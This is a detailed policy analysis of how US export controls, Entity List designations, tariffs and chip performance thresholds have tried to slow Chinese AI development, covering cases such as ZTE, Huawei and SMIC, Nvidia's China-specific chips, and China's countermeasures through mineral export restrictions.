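# US Leverage over Chinese AI Development: Export Controls, Sanctions, Tariffs and China's Responses

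## The AI supply chain and the tools each government holds

The United States and its allies control much of the hardware that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on, and since 2018 the US government has tried to use that position against China. It first pressed the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines, and in October 2022 it restricted AI chips as well. Over the same years it blacklisted Chinese technology firms and imposed tariffs on Chinese imports. China responded by restricting exports of minerals that it refines for most of the world. A trade truce in late 2025 suspended some measures on both sides. The two countries are competing over computing power, or compute, which here means the chips that developers use to train AI models and run them for users.

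### Two kinds of leverage

Leverage here means the ability to slow another country's AI development, or to change its government's conduct, by granting or withholding something it needs. The two are distinct, because a government can cut off an economic flow for years without winning any concessions in negotiations. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can shut its adversaries out. The uses it listed ranged from cutting off economic flows to compelling a change of policy. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) emphasized the bargaining advantage that such a position gives.

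A government can slow a rival by withholding a good only if the rival cannot soon make it or buy it elsewhere, so other sellers must withhold it too. According to a National Academies history, American officials had reached this view by the early Cold War, and they and their allies set up a joint committee, CoCom, to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* says the controls delayed the bloc's technological development but did not prevent it. Congress has since written into the U.S. Code that multilateral controls are "most effective" and that unilateral controls on widely available goods are generally less effective.

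Chip controls also depend on enforcement. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that they assume someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, catch shipments that pass through third countries, and stop barred firms from renting the same computing power over a network. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. One expert in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* blames weak enforcement on a lack of political will. In his view, chips that verify their own location could cut smuggling to negligible levels, and even controls that let some chips through raise China's costs.

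Export controls also hurt the country that imposes them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that they shut US suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and leave it to Chinese rivals. Whether delaying China's AI development is worth that loss depends on timing. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* discusses whether AI with transformative capabilities will arrive within two or three years or take a decade or more. If it takes longer, China has more time to build replacements for what the US withholds.

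Winning concessions requires all of this, and also that Beijing value the withheld good more than whatever Washington asks for and believe that Washington would release it in return. A control that US officials present as a permanent matter of national security gives Beijing no reason to believe that, however much damage the control does. But once officials lift a control in exchange for concessions, it no longer slows Chinese AI development, so using controls to bargain conflicts with using them to slow China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. If that is right, it also limits what Beijing would concede to have them lifted.

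### Why compute matters

AI development also needs data, researchers and ideas, but those cross borders easily. Compute is easier to govern, Ansari explains, because a large training run needs a physical site and a lot of electricity, governments can deny buyers chips, and officials can count the operations a machine performs. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, accordingly treats the chip controls as aimed at AI rather than at China's chip industry for its own sake.

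Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. According to CSIS, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), and a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. Developers also use compute for experiments that never reach a product. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest US models already had 800 billion active parameters (those in use at any one moment), while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which relays the remark, also says that a lab with few chips runs few experiments, so it develops fewer researchers and loses others to better-equipped labs.

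Running a trained model for users, known as inference, requires chips for every request, and the number needed grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. A country short of chips may therefore train a good model but be unable to offer it widely. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) interprets DeepSeek's troubles in early 2025 this way. After releasing its R1 model, the company restricted access to the interface that other software uses to call it, presumably because it lacked chips. The same commentary cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been unused, many of them in badly managed data centres, so a shortage at one company does not prove a national shortage.

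### From design software to the data centre

Engineers design AI chips with electronic design automation software, a market in which US firms held a 96 percent share in about 2021, according to figures collected in Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, mostly from US firms (52 percent) and Britain's Japanese-owned Arm (43 percent). Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts China's share of software and blocks together at 3 percent. Lin cautions that controls on software may be hard to enforce because it is easier to pass on than a machine. The leading AI chip designs are also American. Nvidia accounted for 67 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Google for 18 percent and Amazon for 11 percent, according to Stanford University figures reproduced by the American Action Forum.

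A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the circuit layer by layer on a disc of silicon. One machine lays down a thin film, a lithography machine prints the pattern, an etching machine carves it, and another machine polishes the surface flat. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, US firms had 61 percent of the 2024 market for film-laying (deposition) tools, 59 percent for dry etching and 60 percent for polishing. In lithography, the Netherlands had 79 percent and Japan 17 percent. Manufacturers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, to mass-produce the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for it.

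China's revenue share has grown since 2019 in dry etching, where it reached 11 percent, and in polishing. It has gained almost nothing in lithography, where its main maker, SMEE, has 4 percent of one segment that serves older chips. CSET warns that revenue shares lag behind innovation and exclude tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself, so a Chinese prototype could be further along than these figures reflect.

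Many chip designers own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For advanced chips, this is mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world foundry market at over 78 percent, though Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in emphasising its importance. For AI, the capacity to make advanced chips is a more useful measure. Manufacturing processes are graded in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. Rhodium Group finds that TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres is more than eleven times the capacity that Huawei and SMIC, China's leading foundry, have at 7. SMIC reached 7 nanometres with an older generation of lithography machines, but going smaller without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines means many more faulty chips. China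 has a larger share of older chips, with 40 percent of world production in 2025.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it and supplies data fast enough to keep it working. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung sell about 85 percent of HBM, and the US firm Micron sells the rest. China's ChangXin Memory Technologies aimed to start mass-producing one version in 2026, but Rhodium Group calls its ability to deliver unproven. Until a Chinese supplier succeeds, the supply of memory may limit China's output of finished AI chips more than the supply of processors does.

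Packaging firms then join the processor and memory into one unit and test it. China is stronger at this stage. It has 30 percent of the world's assembly, testing and packaging, according to Evertiq, and MacroPolo ranks China's JCET among the leading firms, alongside Taiwan's ASE and the US firm Amkor. But US firms sell 65 percent of the fabrication tools that advanced packaging requires, while Chinese firms sell 7 percent, according to CSET.

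The finished chips go into data centres. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Rhodium Group, estimated that the United States had 75 percent of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China had 15 percent. China's electricity supply does not limit its AI computing capacity. By 2030 it should have enough electricity to run 280 gigawatts of data centres on US hardware, more than double the capacity Rhodium Group projects for the United States. Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computation, so on Huawei systems the same electricity would deliver the computing of about 110 gigawatts of data centres on US hardware.

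The United States directly controls only part of this chain. The Dutch government decides on exports of EUV machines, and most HBM comes from South Korea, so US power to slow China depends largely on allies. Market shares help gauge only that power, not what Beijing would concede in order to buy more freely.

### The minerals that China refines

At the bottom of the chain, the United States depends on China. China's leverage comes less from mining than from refining, the step that turns ore into usable material. Rhodium Group counts China as the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic materials. The most important case is rare earth magnets. Refiners separate elements such as neodymium, dysprosium and terbium from rare earth ores, and manufacturers combine them with iron and boron to make small, strong magnets for electric cars, robots and chipmaking machines. Nearly all of these magnets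 contain dysprosium or terbium, and China refines nearly all of both, so the chipmaking machines that Washington wants to keep out of China may contain metal refined there.

Germanium is used in the cores of fibre-optic cable. Producers recover it in tiny volumes as a by-product of zinc, and China controls about 79 percent of germanium production. A rack of AI processors can need dozens of times as much fibre-optic cable as an ordinary server rack.

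Beijing can enforce export restrictions without allies when China is the only country that refines a metal. New supply is also slow to develop, with the International Energy Agency estimating a lead time of about eight years for a rare earth mine outside China. High prices would still attract competitors, and the United States, Canada and Belgium already have a small germanium network they could expand. Beijing has restricted exports of some minerals since 2023. Rhodium Group thinks Beijing's near-term aim is to deter Washington from wider limits on chipmaking equipment. On that view, the restrictions serve mainly to influence US policy, although a long cut-off could also delay American data centres.

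### How the legal instruments work

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending specified goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls discussed here. It keeps a control list, which the Congressional Research Service (2009) described, under an earlier statute, as detailed specifications for items with both civilian and military uses. An exporter checks its product and destination against the list and, if the rules require a licence, applies to BIS, which can grant or refuse it. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) brought advanced AI chips, defined by speed, into this system. Such a control affects the US seller first, because it loses an order, and the Chinese buyer later, when existing stocks run short.

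The Entity List names organisations to which nobody may export controlled goods without a licence. News reports often call a listing a sanction, but it does not freeze the organisation's money. A listing first affects the named organisation and its suppliers, and a buyer can try to get around it through a subsidiary or front company. The damage does not always last. Rhodium Group describes the 2022 listing of Yangtze Memory Technologies, a storage chip maker, as a heavy blow, but by early 2026 the company had 13 percent of the world market in its main product.

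TSMC ships from Taiwan and SK Hynix from South Korea, so a rule that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss much of the supply chain. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. For a marked subset of firms on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign direct product rules analysis table* divides the rule into two tests. The first is whether the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The second is whether the seller knows that a marked firm is party to the deal, or that the item will go into something such a firm makes or orders. If both tests are met, a Taiwanese manufacturer needs a US licence to sell a product made in Taiwan. The rule has force because advanced fabs can hardly operate without American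 tools, and its burden falls first on companies in allied countries. In December 2024 the bureau issued further rules of this type, aimed at advanced chipmaking, and added controls on HBM.

A US tariff is a tax on goods imported into the United States. The American importer pays it at the border and then either absorbs the cost or passes it on, while Chinese exporters are hurt when they lose sales or cut prices. In its 2026 priorities, SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, asked Washington to preserve access to critical inputs and to avoid stacking tariffs on the same product, which suggests that some of the cost falls on the chip industry. A tariff does not by itself stop a Chinese lab from buying the same chips as before. It could slow Chinese AI only indirectly, by reducing what Chinese firms earn, so evidence about tariffs nearly always concerns concessions.

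China has similar tools. It can impose tariffs on American goods, and its Ministry of Commerce can require licences to export minerals and magnets, which hurts both Chinese suppliers and the foreign manufacturers that depend on them.

### The counterfactual problem

Any estimate of how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI since 2018 compares its actual progress with the progress it would have made without them. Nobody can observe the latter, so the estimate depends a good deal on the assumptions of whoever makes it.

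AI Frontiers gives one of the fuller accounts of what would have happened if the Dutch government had let the sale through. SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. Beijing would have added public money, and SMIC would have outgrown Samsung and Intel to become second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips. Compared with that outcome, the 200,000 AI chips that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expected Huawei to produce in 2025 make the controls look like a large success. The blocked sale is close to fact, but the later steps are reasonable guesses, each dependent on the one before, and SMIC would still have had to master the EUV machines it bought.

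The opposite conclusion follows if one assumes that, without export controls, Chinese fabs would have kept buying better foreign equipment and domestic suppliers would have stayed small. CSET thinks export controls have almost certainly helped raise demand for Chinese chipmaking tools, and CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports a projection that domestic suppliers would take 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026. But Beijing was funding self-sufficiency in chips well before 2018, so some of this growth would have happened anyway. Domestic suppliers' market share also rises when foreign chips leave the market, even if domestic output does not grow.

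Evidence from AI models has the same problem. Brookings infers from the capable models of DeepSeek and Alibaba that the controls have had limited effect, but this doesn't show how strong those models would have been with more chips. Chinese models have trailed US ones by three to fourteen months since 2023, on an index that Rhodium Group cites, but chips are only one possible reason for the gap. Some Chinese developers also got around the controls by smuggling chips, renting compute abroad, or training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Only the effect of the controls as enforced can be observed, and it may be a good deal weaker than the effect of the controls as written.

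Comparing restricted goods with unrestricted ones gives limited evidence of whether denying China technology works. In older chips, where China could buy most of the machines it wanted, its share of world production rose from about 17 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2025, while in advanced chips it remains far behind TSMC. Denial could explain this difference, but so could the much greater difficulty of making advanced chips.

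When Beijing makes a concession after Washington tightens or loosens a control, it may have been ready to do so anyway. Rhodium Group suggests that by mid-2026 a shared fear of AI-driven cyberattacks was moving both governments towards common rules on access to the most powerful models. If Beijing wants such rules for its own protection, Washington does not need to offer it chips in return for accepting them.

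## 2018 to 2022: from sanctions on Huawei to controls on AI chips

Between 2018 and 2022, the US government moved from punishing individual Chinese firms to restricting a class of technology for all of China. The early cases are useful evidence because companies publish accounts, so the damage from losing American supplies is easier to observe in one firm than across China's AI industry.

### The ban on ZTE

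ZTE was China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment. In March 2017 it agreed to pay $1.19 billion for conspiring to break the US trade embargo on Iran, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order*. The settlement included a ban on American supplies, which the department suspended as long as ZTE complied with the settlement. In April 2018 the department activated the ban for seven years. According to Fortune's *The U.S. Has Banned Chinese Telecoms Firm ZTE From Buying American Tech* (2018), it did so because ZTE had paid full bonuses to employees involved in the illegal shipments and had failed to reprimand them.

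The ban covered even off-the-shelf components and ordinary commercial software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018). US companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm chips and Corning glass, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. Within a month, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. Its revenue fell by about 21 percent in 2018, and it lost about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion).

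President Trump then reversed course, announcing in May that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. ZTE replaced several top executives before the ban ended, paid a further $1 billion and accepted outside monitors. The Bureau of Industry and Security lifted the ban in July but kept a suspended $400 million penalty and the option to impose a new ten-year ban during a ten-year probation. ZTE was profitable again in 2019.

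ZTE, which could not operate without American parts, had conceded almost everything Washington asked of it, but the Chinese government conceded much less, if anything. Two weeks after the ban on ZTE ended, Qualcomm abandoned its purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP because Chinese regulators had still not approved it.

### Huawei and the foundry in Taiwan

Huawei was the world's largest telecoms equipment maker, and several governments feared that Chinese intelligence could use its 5G networks for spying. In January 2019 US prosecutors accused Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran and stealing trade secrets, and in May BIS put it on the Entity List (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024). According to the World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), the listing stopped Google from providing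 services for new Huawei phones, which led Huawei to develop its own operating system.

Huawei's revenue nevertheless grew by 19 percent in 2019, to 859 billion yuan. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed the processors for its best phones, and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan. An ordinary Entity List entry did not cover these chips. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign foundries made with American equipment. In August it extended the rule again, to chips that other companies designed and sold to Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September.

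Huawei had stockpiled chips, which delayed the damage, and it became the world's largest smartphone maker for part of 2020. But its phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021, partly because it sold its cheaper brand, Honor. Its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, to 637 billion yuan. This sequence suggests that control over the foundry did far more harm than the original listing.

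Huawei responded by raising its research and development budget from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*. In August 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, and by 2024 its revenue had returned to 862 billion yuan, close to the 2020 peak. Huawei's present AI chips also depend on SMIC. Paul Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on China and a critic of the controls, notes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that Washington also licensed some sales to both Huawei and SMIC.

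The Huawei case is strong evidence that the United States could slow a leading Chinese firm for about three or four years, though it offers little evidence of US power over the Chinese government. Trump suggested in 2019 that Huawei might become part of a trade deal, but the January 2020 agreement left the company on the Entity List.

### SMIC and the Dutch machines

BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, citing its activities with China's military-industrial complex. The terms were narrower than Huawei's, with a presumption of denial only for licences covering items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. SMIC could still hope to buy American equipment for older chips. Its revenue rose from $3.9 billion in 2020 to $7.3 billion in 2022, during a worldwide chip shortage. The listing therefore did little to limit the company's size, and any effect would have been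 on how advanced its chips became.

The more important denial had come earlier, over an EUV machine that SMIC ordered from ASML in 2018. The machine contained too little American content for US export rules to cover it, so US officials lobbied the Dutch government, whose licence ASML needed. The Dutch let the existing licence lapse in 2019 and did not issue another. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

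That decision mattered more than most later rules because Chinese foundries had no EUV machines and no other supplier to buy them from. By contrast, Crosignani and colleagues describe how Chinese firms, once cut off from American chip technology, bought more of ASML's older lithography machines for years before the Dutch restricted those as well. The later limits on Nvidia's sales were also effective largely because of the EUV denial, since a ban on buying chips does more damage if domestic foundries cannot make equivalents.

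CSIS credits the equipment controls with holding China at 7 nanometres in the near term, but it also cites reports that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, using former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. The prototype is still some way from the machines a foundry needs, which must run reliably for months, but if the reports are right, the controls will not keep China from having EUV machines indefinitely. This evidence concerns the power to slow China rather than to win concessions, because the Netherlands withheld the machines without asking Beijing for anything.

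### The surveillance companies

In October 2019 BIS listed 28 Chinese organisations for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. They included SenseTime and Megvii, two of China's best-known AI companies, which sold facial-recognition software. The listings could make investors wary even though they did not bar anyone from investing in these companies. Megvii had applied to sell shares in Hong Kong in August 2019 and let the application lapse in 2020.

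A different measure hurt SenseTime's financing more directly. In December 2021, days before SenseTime's share sale in Hong Kong, the US Treasury put the company on a list that bars Americans from investing in companies linked to China's military and surveillance industries. SenseTime postponed the sale and excluded US investors. Chinese investors largely replaced them, with state-backed funds among the main buyers, and the company raised about $740 million before the end of the month.

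The listings also disrupted research partnerships. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had formed a research alliance with SenseTime in 2018, put the relationship under review. It is hard to tell from public evidence how much this slowed either company's research. Washington had justified the listings by citing the Chinese government's conduct in Xinjiang, but there is no sign that they changed that conduct.

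### What the listings did to other firms

Until 2018, BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year, but it has since added an average of 140 a year, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026). All three work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. Huawei and SenseTime are unusual companies, so a larger sample gives a better idea of what a typical listing does. The paper followed 149 listed firms from 2012 to 2024 and compared each with similar firms that BIS had not listed at that point.

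On average, the listed firms' revenue fell by 58 percent relative to the comparison group, their assets by 36 percent and their workforce by 33 percent. The revenue loss was 35 percent after one year and 82 percent after five, though the five-year figure covers only firms that BIS listed before 2020. Measures of solvency did not change significantly, so the firms shrank without obviously approaching bankruptcy.

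There are reasons to treat these very large effects with caution. The study could use only 149 of 1,227 listed firms, and it required at least three years of accounts after the listing, which tends to leave out firms that closed. It also could not detect whether owners moved business into new companies that were not on the list. If they did, some of the missing revenue simply moved to those companies. The average firm in the sample had revenue of about 700 million yuan before its listing, roughly a thousandth of Huawei's, and a small company with few political connections may have much more trouble than Huawei replacing an American supplier.

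Crosignani and colleagues matched listed Chinese firms to their American suppliers, then compared those suppliers with other US exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. The suppliers complied with the law and went further than it required. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than the comparison exporters did, probably because they feared that these customers would resell to the listed firms or be listed themselves. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries.

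This hurt the American suppliers, whose shares lost 2.5 percent, relative to what market movements would predict, in the 20 days after an announcement. The average loss in market value was $857 million per company, or $130 billion for all 156 suppliers in the sample. These figures do not measure lost sales. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, but their investment did not drop significantly. The study does not estimate the value of any gain in security.

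The listed Chinese firms replaced their lost American suppliers with domestic ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Foreign companies that already sold to them earned more revenue, especially those based in US-allied countries. This supports the older view that unilateral controls lose much of their effect when allies keep selling. These findings don't necessarily contradict the MITRE results, because the data don't show whether the new suppliers' products are as good as the American ones.

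### Did the sanctions make Chinese firms more inventive?

The evidence is divided on the common objection that the controls push Chinese companies to invent what they can no longer buy. Cao and colleagues compared 182 listed firms with unlisted firms that had similar patent records, and found that listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 percent, or 14.0 percent after using citation counts to adjust for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Firms that already held large numbers of patents were less affected.

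Other studies find the opposite. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* examined companies traded on mainland Chinese stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that patent applications and research spending rose after a company was added to the Entity List. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that research intensity at publicly traded manufacturers rose by 16.58 percent in the following year.

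The findings probably disagree in part because research intensity is research spending divided by a firm's assets or sales, so it can rise simply because the firm shrinks. Hayakawa and Yang examined spending and assets separately from 2015 to 2022 and found that listed firms' assets fell while their research spending did not change significantly. On this evidence, Huawei's growing research budget was an exception. The most strictly treated firms also received more government subsidies, so the Chinese state absorbed some of the cost.

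The strongest evidence for the objection comes from an earlier rule. In 2007 Washington restricted certain goods with possible military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese importers of those goods with importers of goods that narrowly escaped the rule. The affected firms raised research spending by 49.1 percent and patenting by 41.3 percent. This comparison is more reliable than one between listed firms and all others, because BIS chooses which firms to list. But the 2007 rule restricted only particular products, whereas an Entity List entry can cut a firm off from nearly all its American suppliers and many of its American collaborators. Firms may find it easier to develop substitutes for restricted products than to make up for that larger loss.

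Tariffs may have reduced Chinese research too. *The Impact of the Trade War* (2024) attributes a 15.4 percent fall in Chinese firms' research spending to US tariffs on their exports, and argues that a smaller American market gave them less reason to compete there. The same study found no significant effect from sanctions. None of this research measures AI capability directly, and patent counts are a poor guide to whether a company can train a frontier model.

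### The rule of 7 October 2022

By 2022 US officials knew that their export rules could restrict a foundry in Taiwan, and that listing one Chinese firm left others free to keep buying. On 7 October 2022 BIS issued a rule that applied to all of China. It required licences for AI chips above set performance limits and for computers containing them, and it extended the foreign direct product rule to such chips made abroad. It also covered parts for Chinese supercomputers and equipment for advanced chip factories. US citizens and residents now needed a licence to help those factories, which forced American toolmakers to withdraw staff from them.

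BIS justified the rule on military and human rights grounds, arguing that China could use advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its population. CSIS instead describes the purpose as preventing China from building a chip industry that could compete with American and allied manufacturers at the most advanced level. Triolo finds both motives in official statements, but cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, who holds that export controls were not designed to preserve US technological dominance. Holding back an industry requires restricting ordinary commercial buyers, whom controls aimed only at keeping chips out of weapons could in principle leave alone.

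Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced the broader aim three weeks before. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the old policy as a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He argued that it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He said the controls imposed on Russia that year had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He argued that controls could harm an adversary and weaken its military over time, as well as keep it from acquiring new technology.

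Under a sliding scale, the best chip China may buy improves as the American frontier advances, so the gap stays about the same. Under a fixed limit, the gap grows every year unless Chinese firms find another source. Triolo objects that officials never properly defined the frontier they were protecting. The October rule set the limit for logic chips at 16 and 14 nanometres, when leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5, and he argues that such limits damaged American toolmakers without a clear gain in security. But if the aim is the largest possible lead, one would expect a limit well behind the frontier, since it also hampers the factories that would have to catch up first.

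The new aim left less room for bargaining. ZTE could buy American parts again after paying a fine and replacing its managers, but the October rule set no terms on which Chinese firms or Beijing could regain access.

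## 2022 to 2024: chip limits and the chips built to fit them

The October 2022 rule defined restricted chips by their specifications, so designers could see what they were still allowed to sell. Nvidia had a compliant chip on the Chinese market within about a month. Over the next two years, BIS rewrote the chip limits, the Netherlands and Japan added controls on machines, and Huawei obtained processors from TSMC through an intermediary. Nearly all the evidence from this period concerns US power to slow Chinese AI rather than to win concessions.

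### The 2022 test and Nvidia's answer

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and reached a processing score of 4,800. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits each operation handled. AI chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The bureau used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed, but ignored speeds that depended on skipping zeros in the data.

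The first condition reflected how developers train large models, which is by spreading the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. Slow links leave those chips idle. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Both limits were therefore at or just below the A100's specifications.

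Nvidia had strong reasons to stay in China, which accounted for 26 percent of its revenue in its 2022 financial year, according to TechNode's *GPU giant Nvidia offers A800 for Chinese clients* (2022). US officials had warned the company in late August 2022 that its best data-centre chips would need licences. Nvidia estimated that the limits could affect about $400 million of Chinese sales in a single quarter, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). By early November, Chinese server makers were advertising the A800, which had the A100's processing speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. The rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600, so Nvidia stressed that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

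Nvidia later did the same with the H100, the A100's much faster successor. The Chinese version, the H800, had links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Nvidia also reduced the H800's 64-bit performance, which matters for scientific simulation but much less for AI (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

The links that Nvidia slowed in the A800 mainly connect chips within a server, typically eight of them. Servers communicate over a separate, even slower network that the chip test did not cover. An industry analyst told Reuters that the A800's slower links were a clear disadvantage in a data centre that used thousands of chips, but engineers can organise a training run so that less data crosses the links, as DeepSeek later did with H800s. BIS eventually concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training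 capability", in words quoted by CSET.

Chinese companies could therefore buy good training chips legally for about a year. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. They were buying partly to meet demand for AI after the release of ChatGPT and partly because they feared that Washington would close the gap in the export rules.

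### Processing performance and density

BIS did so on 17 October 2023. It dropped the link-speed condition and relied on processing performance, which it now called total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula as:

TPP = 2 × MAC × b

MAC is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and b is the bit length. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. The formula multiplies by two because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. If a chip has several modes, its highest score counts.

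Keeping the limit at 4,800 would have stopped the A800 and H800, but Chinese developers could still have bought larger numbers of slightly weaker chips. CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the limit to 1,600 for this reason. A limit of 1,600 alone would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips, which officials did not want to control, so they added a second measure, performance density. This is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres, not counting separate stacks of memory. A die is a piece of silicon cut from the disc on which a fab makes chips.

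Density distinguishes a modern chip from an older one that needs more silicon for the same work. Measuring it also stops designers from escaping the controls by making smaller chips. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. A quarter-sized version would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 19.4. Mounting several small chips on one circuit board doesn't get around the TPP limit, because the rule adds their performance together.

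The 2023 rule restricted two groups of data-centre chips. Chips in the first group needed a full licence, which BIS would normally refuse for China. This group covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Chips in the second group needed an expedited licence for China. This group covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS wanted to catch chips that were below the 2022 limits but still useful for training AI with military applications.

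The table applies both tests to Nvidia's main chips. The operations are 8-bit ones, and multiplying them by eight gives the TPP.

| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Density | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | China sale under 2022 test | China sale under 2023 test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
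| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

*Wafer Wars*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says the new test covered Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre chip that few had expected it to include. Chips designed for other uses, such as gaming, were restricted only if their TPP was 4,800 or more, and the rules for them were lighter. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, met that threshold and now needed an expedited licence for China.

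BIS also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, to prevent resale to China. Companies headquartered in China now needed a licence to buy the most restricted chips anywhere in the world. This stopped Chinese firms from equipping their own data centres abroad with H100s, though they could still rent H100s from foreign cloud companies.

The chip limits were due to take effect in mid-November. But within days of publishing the rule, the US government told Nvidia that the strictest part, for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, applied immediately, TMTPost reported. That left Chinese customers little time to collect the A800s and H800s they had ordered.

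### A weak training chip that serves models well

In November 2023, details emerged of Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with most of its processing capacity removed, so its density fell along with its TPP. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which it would have needed an expedited licence. Its density of 2.9, reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs For Chinese Market*, is below the relevant limit of 3.2.

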